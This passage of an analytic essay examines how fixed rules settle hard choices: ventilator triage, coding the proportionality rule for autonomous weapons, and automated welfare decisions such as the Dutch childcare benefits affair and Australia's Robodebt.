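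Plans for rationing ventilators in a pandemic sort patients into broad groups, then use other rules to choose within a group. New York State's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) sort patients into a few groups by their chance of surviving, and choose at random when a group has more patients than there are ventilators. They allow a preference for children as a tie-breaker in limited circumstances. *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), by Douglas White and Bernard Lo, groups patients by a priority score. The accompanying model policy for hospitals breaks ties in favour of younger patients, who have had less chance to live through life's stages, and uses a lottery if patients are still tied.

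Patients in the same group may have slightly different chances of survival, and the protocol ignores the difference. This can be reasonable, because doctors' estimates are rough and a small difference is a poor reason to let one person die instead of another. The drawback is that two patients just on either side of a cut-off get very different treatment.

### Criteria first, then a fair procedure

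Ventilator protocols use medical criteria to rule patients in or out, then use another method to choose among those who remain. Some philosophers defend a more general version of this method, which they call a *hybrid* approach, for health budgets. It first eliminates options that are clearly worse on criteria such as improving total health, reducing inequality and helping the worst off, then uses a fair process, such as public deliberation, to choose among the options the criteria leave incomparable.

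The argument for combining criteria with a fair process is that each has faults on its own. Criteria that rank every option impose the same trade-offs on every society and give the people affected no say. Without criteria, a fair process can still produce a bad decision. Norman Daniels's influential account of fair rationing, *accountability for reasonableness*, requires decision-makers to rely on relevant reasons, publish them, allow appeals and enforce these conditions. A panel could meet most of these requirements and still waste money or put men before women. If some options are incomparable, the criteria can exclude waste and discrimination and leave other choices to the process.

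Critics ask why the hybrid needs incomparability when it could treat the remaining options as equally good. Its defenders reply with the small-improvement test. If options A and B were equal, the slightest change to A's score would settle the choice without the panel, but if they are incomparable, the panel still has to decide after a small change. This reply is convincing for choices such as whether to fund mental health care or treatment for back pain, where few people would let a trivial difference in cost decide.

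Another objection is that a further criterion could break the deadlock without any deliberation. The defenders answer that an unrestricted tie-breaker can make choices inconsistent. Suppose the hospital breaks deadlocks by price, and A-minus is the cheapest treatment, followed by B and then A. When all three are available, A rules out A-minus, and B is cheaper than A, so the hospital funds B. If the manufacturer withdraws A, only A-minus and B remain, and the hospital funds A-minus because it is cheaper. Patients on B would then lose their treatment because A, which the hospital was not funding, had become unavailable.

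The ventilator protocols avoid this objection because group membership carries over: if one patient is in the same group as a second, and the second is in the same group as a third, then the first and third are in the same group too. Breaking ties by age within each group therefore gives a consistent order. The objection applies when the criteria leave options incomparable in a way that doesn't carry over, as with A, B and A-minus.

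The remaining objection is that the panel's verdict is itself a tie-breaker, so it should be just as likely to cause inconsistency. Defenders reply that people create the reasons a decision process produces, so they can set conditions on those reasons in advance. A hospital can instruct its panel to produce a rule, such as a weight on survival, that never makes B's place depend on whether A is available. Different societies could then choose different weights, which would not happen if the theory itself fixed the weight.

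That reply only partly succeeds. The instruction, rather than the panel, prevents the inconsistency, and a designer could apply the same instruction to a tie-breaker that no panel had discussed. A panel that decides case by case without the instruction could be as inconsistent as the price rule. The panel does add legitimacy, because the people who live with the weight have had a chance to influence it. Defenders of the hybrid also concede that leaving more to people's judgment gives their prejudices more influence, so a hospital that adopts the approach needs to check whether its panel's choices consistently disadvantage one group.

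### Checks for a clinical tool

Besides running the general tests for a picking rule, a reviewer of a clinical tool should go through these points before the tool reaches patients and again whenever its evidence, weights or underlying model change.

- *Outcomes.* List what the tool scores and ask patients what is missing. A tool for prostate cancer that uses only survival or general quality of life will miss incontinence.
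- *Evidence.* Check whether the figures describe patients who were offered a treatment or patients who received it, and whether doctors diagnosed them by current methods.
- *Weights.* Run the same patient with several sets of weights that real patients hold. If the recommendation changes, the tool should say so on the screen. For tools that count costs, run the full range of official values for a QALY.
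- *Output.* Find a condition for which the guideline offers several treatments and check that the tool shows all of them.
- *Language models.* Put each dilemma to the model at least ten times, with permission to decline. Reverse the patient's stated wishes and check whether the recommendation responds. Compare the answers with those of local doctors and patients.
- *Scarce resources.* Ask who approved the cut-offs and tie-breakers, and whether a patient can appeal before the organ or ventilator goes to someone else.
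- *Discretion.* Where people make the final choice, compare their decisions by patients' sex, ethnicity, age and disability.

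## Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A clinical program can usually show a patient every undominated treatment and wait for an answer, but the weapon either attacks or holds fire at each moment, so waiting means holding fire. The law of war's proportionality rule applies to this choice, but it requires comparing expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

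### The proportionality rule

The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule covers deaths, injuries and damage that are side effects of attacking a military target. It never permits deliberate attacks on civilians, however large the advantage. States outside the Protocol, such as the United States, must follow an almost identical rule of customary law.

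In 2000, a committee reported to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year. It found the rule easy to state but hard to apply, because the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values". Some cases are clear. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, while a farmer ploughing a nearby field doesn't make an ammunition dump immune from attack. For the cases in between, the committee listed questions that the rule leaves open:

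- how much weight to give to military advantage and to civilian harm
- what to count on each side
- over what period and area to count it
- how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops in order to spare civilians.

The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same answers, or that commanders with different backgrounds would always agree. It proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, but accepted that people could still disagree in close cases.

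Military advantage and civilian harm can sometimes be measured in the same unit. Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who would trade soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. This helps only when the advantage consists of soldiers' lives, and commanders can rarely say how many lives a captured road will save. Civilian harm also comes in different kinds. Zając asks whether making twenty families homeless is better or worse than killing one person, and thinks that anyone who offered an exact exchange rate would seem insane.

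Most close cases are not ties by the small-improvement test, because slightly reducing the expected damage to a warehouse will rarely settle them. The word "excessive" may also be vague, and states have not agreed on a sharper definition.

### Turning the rule into code

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, describes a hypothetical system that applies the legal tests itself. The three wanted to show that programmers could write such tests, but they do not claim that anyone could build the whole system today. The system gives each possible attack one number for military advantage and another for incidental civilian harm. It then applies several tests, three of which compare those numbers.

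| Test | Duty in the Protocol | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | If targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | If the advantages are similar and the first target involves less harm, select the first, else select the second |
| Proportionality | Don't cause excessive harm | Harm divided by advantage must not exceed a threshold, p |
| Minimisation | Take feasible precautions to minimise harm | Select the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage |

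Suppose target J has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 5, while target K has an advantage of 4 and a harm of 1. J offers more advantage and K involves less harm, so neither dominates the other. The duty about choosing targets doesn't apply, because the advantages are not similar, but the formula for that duty selects one anyway. Whenever the advantages differ, the formula's condition fails and the "else" branch selects the target labelled second, which is K if J is labelled first and J if K is labelled first.

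The formula may even select a dominated target. Suppose target M has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1, while target N has an advantage of 4 and a harm of 5. M is better on both counts, but the formula selects N if M is labelled first.

In the full system an attack must pass every test, which prevents some of these errors but creates another. Suppose p is 0.6 and J and K meet all the other requirements. J's ratio of harm to advantage is 0.5 and K's is 0.25. Both ratios are below p, so both attacks count as proportionate, and the minimisation test selects K.

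| Labelled first | Choice of target | Minimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | K | K | Attack K |
| K | J | K | Hold fire, because no target passes both tests |

So the labels decide whether the weapon fires at all. No lawyer would accept that as a reason for either result.

A later version of the framework removes the "else" branch. An option now fails the test only if another option has exactly the same advantage and involves less harm. J and K therefore both pass regardless of their order, which fixes the labelling fault. But the Protocol refers to a "similar" advantage, and under the new test a target with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 5 passes even if another target has an advantage of 9.9 and a harm of 1.

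Treating advantages within one point of each other as similar would handle that case, but it has the same weakness as treating small differences in survival as ties. If three targets have advantages of 10, 9.2 and 8.4 and harms of 5, 4 and 3, the second rules out the first because it has a similar advantage and less harm, and the third rules out the second for the same reason. The remaining target's advantage is 1.6 points below the highest, which is more than the one-point difference the rule treats as similar.

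The later version also changes the proportionality formula by replacing harm with a civilian welfare score, which rises as harm falls. An attack passes if its advantage is no greater than p times that score. This reverses the rule. If the welfare score is 2 and p is 5, an attack with an advantage of 10 passes, while one with an advantage of 11 and the same harm fails. The mistake may only be in the notation, but a programmer who followed the formula would reproduce it.

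### What the ratio adds to the law

Even with these faults corrected, the minimisation test would still rank all targets by the ratio of harm to advantage, and the Protocol contains no such ranking. If target L has an advantage of 40 and a harm of 4, its ratio is 0.1, so the test selects L over K, although L involves four times as much harm. A commander might defend choosing L, but not on the grounds that it minimises harm.

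The threshold p is also an addition to the Protocol. J is lawful if p is 0.6 and unlawful if p is 0.4, and nothing in the Protocol favors either value. The threshold also depends on the scoring scale, since scoring advantage out of 100 instead of 10 would require p to be one-tenth as large.

Kwik and colleagues suggest that people could score example outcomes and a program could learn to predict those scores. They acknowledge that such assessments are qualitative and subjective, and that commanders don't put numbers on them. But people would have to give a score even when they found a case unclear, so the program would never learn which cases those were.

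The tests can also interfere with each other. Suppose the commander requires an advantage of at least 5. K fails that requirement, but J still fails minimisation because K has a lower ratio, so the program rejects J because of an option it isn't allowed to choose. Removing ineligible options before comparing the rest would prevent this. The checks used for other picking rules, such as reordering the options, would reveal these faults without any military data.

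Other attempts to specify the rule use categories. J. D. Wright, whose proposal Zając discusses, classifies both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage is clearly excessive, and marginal harm for a substantial advantage is clearly acceptable. This avoids false precision, but commanders then have to argue about what "moderate" means. In close cases, where harm and advantage fall in the same category, Wright's default is to count the attack as proportionate, though he advises against such attacks in counterinsurgency.

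### How the wording settles unclear cases

Suppose that expected harm and advantage are incomparable. Two rules that sound alike then give opposite answers.

| Rule | Harm is clearly excessive | Harm and advantage are incomparable | Advantage clearly outweighs harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid an attack if its harm is excessive | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Forbid an attack unless its advantage outweighs its harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

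If every harm could be ranked against every advantage, and "excessive" just meant that harm outweighed advantage, the two rules would differ only on exact ties. If some pairs are incomparable, the rules also differ on all of those. A slight change in harm or advantage usually leaves a case in the middle column, so the rules may differ on a large share of difficult decisions.

The Protocol uses the first wording. It forbids excessive harm and doesn't require anyone to show that the advantage is greater. Zając therefore reports that the law permits an attack in cases of doubt, and cites the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who thinks "excessive" refers to cases where the disproportion is not in doubt. The Rome Statute, which defines war crimes for the International Criminal Court, makes conviction even harder, since the harm must be "clearly excessive".

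The 1987 Red Cross commentary on the Protocol is less consistent. One passage gives commanders "a fairly broad margin of judgment". Another says that where there is reason for hesitation, the interests of civilians should prevail. Zając reads the second passage narrowly, as covering only doubt about whether the harm is excessive, so that some disproportion is still allowed. But that is the doubt in the middle column. The natural reading of the passage supports holding fire, although the treaty's wording does not require it.

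An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, raises the question of whether a commander may attack when the expected losses are neither evidently excessive nor evidently acceptable. A report that the article discusses states only that attackers have a margin of judgement, provided they gather the necessary information and assess it reasonably and in good faith.

A commander who studies a close case and decides to attack has exercised her judgement, and the law gives her some margin to do so. A program exercises no judgement if it is set to attack whenever civilian harm and military advantage are incomparable and no rule forbids the attack. The margin could cover the person who chose that default, if she considered the kinds of cases in which it would apply, but it is harder to see how it could cover a default that nobody examined.

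The legal scholar Adil Haque defends the stricter rule on ethical grounds. He argues that harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate, so soldiers should refrain from attacks that are not clearly proportionate. A military can adopt this default without breaking the law, which sets only a minimum, but it will forgo some attacks that would have been justified.

The choice also matters more when a program applies it repeatedly. If commanders disagree about close cases, some will attack and others will refrain, but a weapon with a permissive default will attack in every one. In its *Kupreškić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) suggested that a series of attacks in the grey area might together be unlawful, even if none was clearly unlawful alone. The ICTY committee, more cautiously, denied that lawful attacks could become a crime merely by adding up, and took the judgment to mean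 that civilian victims should be weighed against the goals of the campaign as a whole. On either view, checking each attack separately is not enough.

### When an attack has to stop

The Protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the expected harm would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, explains that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates and must account for changes on the ground. A weapon that makes one calculation at launch and never updates it can't carry out this duty by itself, so a person would have to.

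The duty to cancel an attack uses the same word, "excessive", so it doesn't make the default stricter. If an attack was clearly proportionate at launch and the comparison then becomes unclear, the text doesn't require anyone to stop it. A military that follows Haque's rule only when it launches attacks would therefore refuse to start an attack in an unclear case but continue one that became unclear a minute later, even if the expected harm and advantage were identical. To avoid this inconsistency, it needs to apply the stricter rule to cancelling as well.

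A duty to cancel an attack is no help once the attack can't be stopped. The ICTY committee examined NATO's April 1999 strike on a Serbian railway bridge, in which a passenger train came into view less than a second before the first bomb hit, too late for the operator to divert it. He then launched a second bomb at the far end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee didn't recommend a criminal investigation of this or any other incident in the campaign. But the second bomb was a separate choice, and whoever made it had to consider the train, so a program would need to make a new decision at the same point.

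### Making the judgement in advance

Zając accepts that no machine short of human-level intelligence can judge whether harm is excessive. He argues that a weapon often doesn't need to, because estimating the harm, assessing the advantage and comparing the two are separate tasks. Software already helps estimate the harm, which is mostly a matter of physics. People can assess the advantage and make the comparison before the weapon is used, and he proposes three ways of arranging this.

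His simplest proposal is to use the weapon only where no civilians are present, as in much naval and air combat. There is then no civilian harm to weigh against military advantage under the proportionality rule, so the default for unclear cases doesn't matter. This is also his safest proposal, although it relies on people correctly judging where civilians are.

For a specific target, a commander can decide beforehand how much civilian harm would be excessive. The weapon estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within that limit. The commander's judgement has what Zając calls an "expiry date", because the target's military importance can change. A railway link will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a building that is vital to a defence may stop mattering within an hour.

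Zając's most disputed proposal sets a limit on civilian deaths for a class of targets, such as tanks in one sector. Commanders would review the limit every few days. Critics call this a "price tag". The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck has objected that nobody can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can give an exact number, but replies that people can agree on clear cases. He thinks reasonable people would usually accept one civilian death to destroy a tank and reject a hundred.

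This reply establishes that some harms are clearly acceptable and others clearly excessive, but a program needs a single limit. Suppose, in abstract units, that everyone accepts a harm of up to 2 for some class of target and rejects anything above 20. A limit of 2 follows Haque's rule, because the weapon then attacks only in clear cases. A limit of 20 follows the permissive default. Any number in between settles cases that the people who set it may have found incomparable. Zając says that his methods would satisfy Haque's stricter standard, but preset limits would do so only if commanders chose a number near the bottom of the range.

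Zając builds in some caution by having the weapon count only the minimum advantage of destroying that kind of equipment and ignore any extra advantage in the particular situation. It would therefore usually underestimate the case for attacking, but it could also overestimate it, for example if its target were a tank that the crew had abandoned. He thinks commanders should allow for such errors when deciding whether to use the weapon.

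Another critic, Daniele Amoroso, thinks price tags would trivialise the judgement by turning it into a calculation. Zając compares price tags to the formulas hospitals use for triage and governments used to distribute Covid vaccines. The comparison supports deciding by a rule that experts drew up in advance. It is a weaker defence of this particular rule, because those formulas divide a benefit among people who all have a claim to it, while a price tag sets how many people an army may kill for its own aims.

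### The case against numbers

Some lawyers reject numerical limits more generally. They argue that militaries have long been tempted to count what is easy to count and neglect the rest, a habit they trace to the American use of statistics in Vietnam. They think proportionality depends on context, experience and good faith, and that a numerical score makes a contestable judgement look more precise than it is. Estimates of deaths, for instance, may leave out later harm to people who lose their water supply or have to leave their homes.

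The critics' best evidence concerns preset casualty limits for human commanders. The United States used *non-combatant casualty cut-off values*, which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval for a strike. Reported values ranged from zero to thirty. The values did not determine whether a strike was lawful, but the critics argue that such numbers act as an anchor, so that officers come to treat deaths below the limit as acceptable. By 2018, the US military had dropped the values from its doctrine.

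The critics also stress the order of the legal duties. Attackers must first take constant care to spare civilians and take all feasible precautions. Proportionality applies only to the harm that remains. A program that first checks whether the expected harm is within its limit may never look for a way to avoid that harm. If its limit is 5 and it finds a plan with an expected harm of 4, it may stop searching even if another plan offers the same advantage with an expected harm of 1.

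This is a strong objection to letting a score decide whether to attack, especially since people tend to approve whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker against a score that can only block an attack. If a program refuses every attack that scores above a limit and sends the rest to a commander who must still look for less harmful alternatives, the limit adds a safeguard, though the anchoring effect remains.

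Human judgement is also biased. Zając notes that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of the plans they favour and to value their own troops above foreign civilians. A vague rule lets them do both, and he cites the lawyer Judith Gardam's conclusion that the lack of precision favours the military. The critics propose training commanders by comparing new cases with past ones, and checking estimates of harm against what happened. Those checks would also improve a preset limit, since commanders could lower it when the weapon's estimates proved too optimistic.

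Some military lawyers argue that the Protocol requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. They see no legal objection to using a machine that could do the analysis at least as well. The text is compatible with this view, but "at least as well" needs a standard, and where reasonable commanders disagree, there is no agreed answer to test the machine against. Tests can show that a program recognises clearly excessive harm, but for cases in the middle column of the table, they can show only which default it follows.

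### When holding fire is dangerous

Haque's rule treats holding fire as the safe option. That is reasonable when a weapon is looking for targets to attack, because missing an opportunity usually means losing some advantage without harming civilians. But if a missile defence system holds fire, the incoming missile may kill people, and a human may not have time to respond to a request for approval.

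Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show both kinds of error. In 1987, the American frigate *Stark* did not fire in its own defence when an Iraqi aircraft hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The following year, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. People made the decisions in both cases, but an automated system could make either error, and a rule that makes one less likely may make the other more likely.

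The remedy is to score holding fire like any other option. Suppose intercepting a missile has an expected civilian harm of 2 from falling debris, and letting it through has an expected civilian harm of 20. Both figures measure harm to civilians, so the comparison is easy and the system should intercept. But if the missile is heading for a military base, the system has to compare soldiers' lives and the defence of the base with harm to civilians from the debris, and there is again no common unit.

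Uncertainty about the target can matter more than either figure. If there is a 5% chance that the object is an airliner with 200 people aboard, firing carries an expected loss of 10 lives from that error alone. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject the idea that the law requires one fixed level of certainty, because a fixed level neither matches practice nor strikes the right balance. For missile defence, this suggests that the required certainty should depend on the consequences of both firing by mistake and failing to fire at a real threat. A crew under attack can't work that out in time, so people have to set the rule beforehand and limit where and when it applies.

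### Policy in late 2026

The US Defense Department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks.

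No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly urged states to agree on one by 2026. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would restrict the others, for example to places without civilians, a limit that resembles Zając's first proposal. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for further talks by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

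The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result, and its mandate does not specify whether the agreement would be legally binding. It reports to a review conference scheduled for November 2026.

Requirements for human judgement or control specify who must be involved, but not what a weapon should do when its operator is out of contact and it is unclear whether the harm would be proportionate to the military advantage. An agreement could require the weapon to hold fire unless the harm is clearly proportionate. Defensive systems would need a separate rule, because people can also die when those systems hold fire.

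## Bureaucracies that apply fixed rules

Housing officials with one empty flat and two families in need usually have a legal duty to decide which family gets the flat, even when their rules don't settle which has the stronger claim. An autonomous weapon can hold fire when it is unclear whether an attack is proportionate, but the officials have no comparable option, because leaving the flat empty would help neither family.

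### The duty to decide

Legislatures often give officials wide freedom in what they decide but rarely let them avoid deciding. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023), a study of Canadian law, notes that much delegated power has only one fixed element, the requirement to make a decision. Where the rules leave nothing to judge, as when any owner who pays and fills in the form gets a dog licence, a court can order officials to act without unreasonable delay.

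The duty also has a practical basis, because claimants usually get nothing while they wait for an answer. Some laws therefore set a default outcome for when an office doesn't reply in time. In France, many applications succeed automatically after two months without a reply.

Courts also have to reach a decision. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses, and both parties can find out beforehand who has that burden. The judge hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court can often correct the result. A benefits program has these safeguards only if someone builds them in.

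### Cut-offs, points, priorities and queues

Offices usually settle such cases with one or more of these devices:

- A *cut-off* divides applicants into those who qualify and those who don't.
- A *points scheme* scores each applicant on several criteria and adds up the results.
- *Strict priority* puts one group ahead of another whatever else is true, such as homeless families ahead of people who have a home.
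- *First come, first served* ranks applicants by the date they applied.

Each device can be arbitrary. In the Netherlands, people whose savings are slightly above a cut-off can lose a whole allowance, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). There is good reason to give earlier applicants priority if waiting is itself a hardship, but this also rewards people who heard about the scheme early and found the forms easy.

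Points schemes depend on exchange rates between criteria, and governments also set such rates in money. Eckersley mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency's *value of a statistical life*, which puts a price on reducing a risk of death by estimating what people would pay to avoid similar risks.

### One point per bedroom

Suppose a council has one flat that would suit either of two households.

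| Household | Medical need (0 to 5) | Bedrooms short | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Owen | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The Khans have the greater medical need, while the Owens are more overcrowded and have waited longer. The council's scheme gives 5 points for each level of medical need, 4 for each missing bedroom and 1 for each year of waiting. The Khans score 15 + 4 + 2 = 21, and the Owens score 5 + 12 + 3 = 20.

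| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 points per missing bedroom | Khans, by 21 to 20 |
| 5 points per missing bedroom | Owens, by 23 to 22 |
| Medical need first | Khans |
| First come, first served | Owens |
| Cut-off at one missing bedroom | Both qualify, so the council needs another rule |

If a missing bedroom counted for 5 points instead of 4, the flat would go to the Owens, although nothing about either household would have changed. The choice is arbitrary if nobody can explain why a bedroom counts for 4 points, perhaps because an official copied the number from an older scheme. A council that had published the proposed number and taken comments on it, as the American transplant network did with its lung scores, could better justify its decision to the Owens, even if 5 would have been just as reasonable.

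### From the front desk to the software

In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky described officials who deal directly with the public as *street-level bureaucrats*. They have too little time for each case and their rules leave room for judgement, so their habits shape the policy that citizens experience.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers were moving this power elsewhere. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updates the argument. Officials first used computers to type up their own decisions. Later they became *screen-level* bureaucrats, who entered forms and checked the results. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, software makes most of the decisions, and much of the discretion lies with the people who write it, although they never see an individual case. If the council's policy says only that overcrowding counts, a programmer may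 end up choosing between 4 and 5 points per bedroom.

By 2014, computers were making 77% of decisions on new child benefit applications in the Netherlands. They also decide about 90% of the country's 11 million yearly tax returns. A tax decision sets a person's official income, which other agencies use to award means-tested support, so one program's default can affect several later decisions. In the two systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

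Both systems send some cases to officials, mainly because of missing data, a link to another country or a risk of fraud. If the data are complete and the only difficulty is a conflict of values, the system treats the case as easy. Under such rules, neither the Khans' case nor the Owens' would reach an official.

The shift is not complete. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in such systems kept some freedom of interpretation but that the software concealed it. Ministers and senior managers must still approve new applications, though a manager can approve a program without knowing which close cases its weights will decide.

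When nobody can make an exception, a claimant whose situation the rule's drafters didn't foresee has no one to persuade. Exceptions also show an official's colleagues where the rule fits badly. Without them, the office has to learn this from complaints and appeals, which many people never make.

### Whether software can exercise discretion

McCann argues that an algorithm cannot itself exercise discretion. By discretion he means reasoned judgement about a particular person's case by someone who considers the relevant factors and commits to the decision. A program with fixed instructions applies judgements its designers made earlier. If it includes a random draw, its answers may vary, but the variation is not based on reasons.

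If a statute calls for judgement and an office lets a program decide, the office *fetters* its discretion, meaning it binds itself in advance instead of considering the case. Canadian courts can overturn a decision on this ground. The discretion has to come from the people who decide whether to use a program, which one to buy, how to design it, what to enter and what to do with the result.

McCann accepts automation where the legislature has left officials nothing to judge, as in British Columbia's moose lottery. This suggests that a random draw is a legitimate way to break ties if the legislature chose it for that purpose, but would fetter officials' discretion if a programmer added it to get through cases that a statute told them to consider individually.

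He also accepts software as an aid. In his example, an animal charity's program recommends whether to let someone adopt an abandoned dog, and an employee reads the application before following the recommendation. But if managers set a quota that employees can meet only by relying on the program, the employees may stop forming opinions of their own.

A critic could reply that claimants care about getting the right result, not whether a person felt committed to it. This objection is strong when there is a right result, such as the correct amount of tax, but weaker for the Khans and the Owens. If neither family has the better claim, a program can't be more accurate than an official, so it matters more who had the authority to choose and can answer for the choice.

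### Discretion in a rigid system

*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) compares algorithmic systems to the rigid organisations that the sociologist Michel Crozier studied. Crozier defined a bureaucracy as an organisation that can't flexibly correct its behaviour when it makes errors. He found that strict rules leave some discretion in place and concentrate it wherever uncertainty remains. In the factories of a French state monopoly, for example, maintenance workers gained power because machines broke down unpredictably and only they could repair them.

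Virginia Eubanks investigated a Los Angeles system that ranks homeless people for housing. One algorithm scored people's answers to a standard survey, and another matched them with available homes. Staff at different agencies recorded answers differently because they were influenced by applicants' attitudes and by their own ideas of how the system should work. Staff could therefore change the ranking, even though it was calculated automatically.

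In the council's scheme, if an employee records the Khans' medical need as 2 instead of 3, their score falls from 21 to 16 and the Owens get the flat. A reviewer who checks only the weights would miss this.

Pääkkönen and colleagues draw on three cases from other researchers' work, so they can't show how often discretion moves in this way. They recommend that designers identify the points where uncertainty remains and support human judgement there. Under this approach, the council would tell officials when two families are close and ask them to explain their choice, instead of leaving the result to whoever fills in the form.

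### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years, its tax office reclaimed the full amount from many parents who had made small mistakes. If a family received €12,000 in a year but could not prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share of the costs, the office could demand all €12,000 back.

*Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion piece on the Dutch website Joop, also accuses the authorities of treating parents as fraudsters without evidence and says objecting was almost pointless. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following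 month.

The tax office had to recover public money from people who hadn't met the conditions, but full recovery could ruin a family. In effect, it gave recovery strict priority and left hardship out of the decision. This fixed rule was partly an interpretation of the law. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, had long accepted that the law required it. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the office could set the allowance in proportion to what parents had paid and had to weigh the consequences of recovery.

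The affair supports Eckersley's concern about rigid bureaucracies, because a rule hid a conflict of values that officials should have weighed. It is weaker evidence that the values were incomparable. Almost anyone would think it wrong to reclaim €12,000 over a missing €300, so cases like this show that the rule was crude, not that the choice was hard. The choice would be harder if a family had hidden half its income and would lose its home if it repaid. A conflict of values also does not explain why officials accused parents of fraud without evidence.

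Compensating the parents has involved a harder trade-off, between speed and accuracy. About 69,000 people registered, and the authorities recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, according to the Dutch government web page *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). Parents can claim more for further damage, such as the loss of a home or job.

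One committee assesses such damage individually. In March 2026 it had a queue of about 9,000 parents, which would have taken another 15 years to clear, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government therefore asked those parents to choose between two faster routes, both using flat rates for each kind of damage. The writer in Joop objects that flat rates treat someone who was trapped for two years like someone who lived in uncertainty for sixteen. Parents in exceptional situations can still request an individual calculation afterwards, but the amount may be lower.

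Even the faster routes have fallen behind. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that a foundation that listens to parents' accounts before assessing the damage was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026. It needed to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. An online service can make an offer within a month, while the foundation takes about three, yet four in five parents choose the foundation. This suggests that many people will accept a longer wait in order to be heard, though some may expect a better offer there.

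The government is now changing the rules on both redress and allowances. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify the steps, deadlines and support for parents. It also promised a wider reform plan by the end of 2026, and is working on paying childcare organisations directly instead of paying parents an allowance. Direct payment would avoid most of the conflict over recovery, because parents would have no allowance to repay.

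### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a less suitable example, although critics often cite it as a failure of automated government. It began in 2015 to recover about A$1.5 billion in overpaid benefits. A program compared benefit records with tax records and averaged people's income over time. The scheme pursued almost 500,000 people for unlawful debts, according to *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt рекомендует возбуждение ряда административных и уголовных*, a Russian-language report from the Australian public broadcaster SBS.

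The averaging led the program to claim debts that people didn't owe. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She earns A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The program then treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when she earned nothing. Her payslips are enough to correct the mistake, without any weighing of values.

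The government stopped the scheme in 2019, and the Federal Court ruled it unlawful the same year. In 2023, a Royal Commission described it as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations, as reported in The Mandarin's *Government’s ‘anti-welfare’ robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice*. The government had settled a claim by victims for A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

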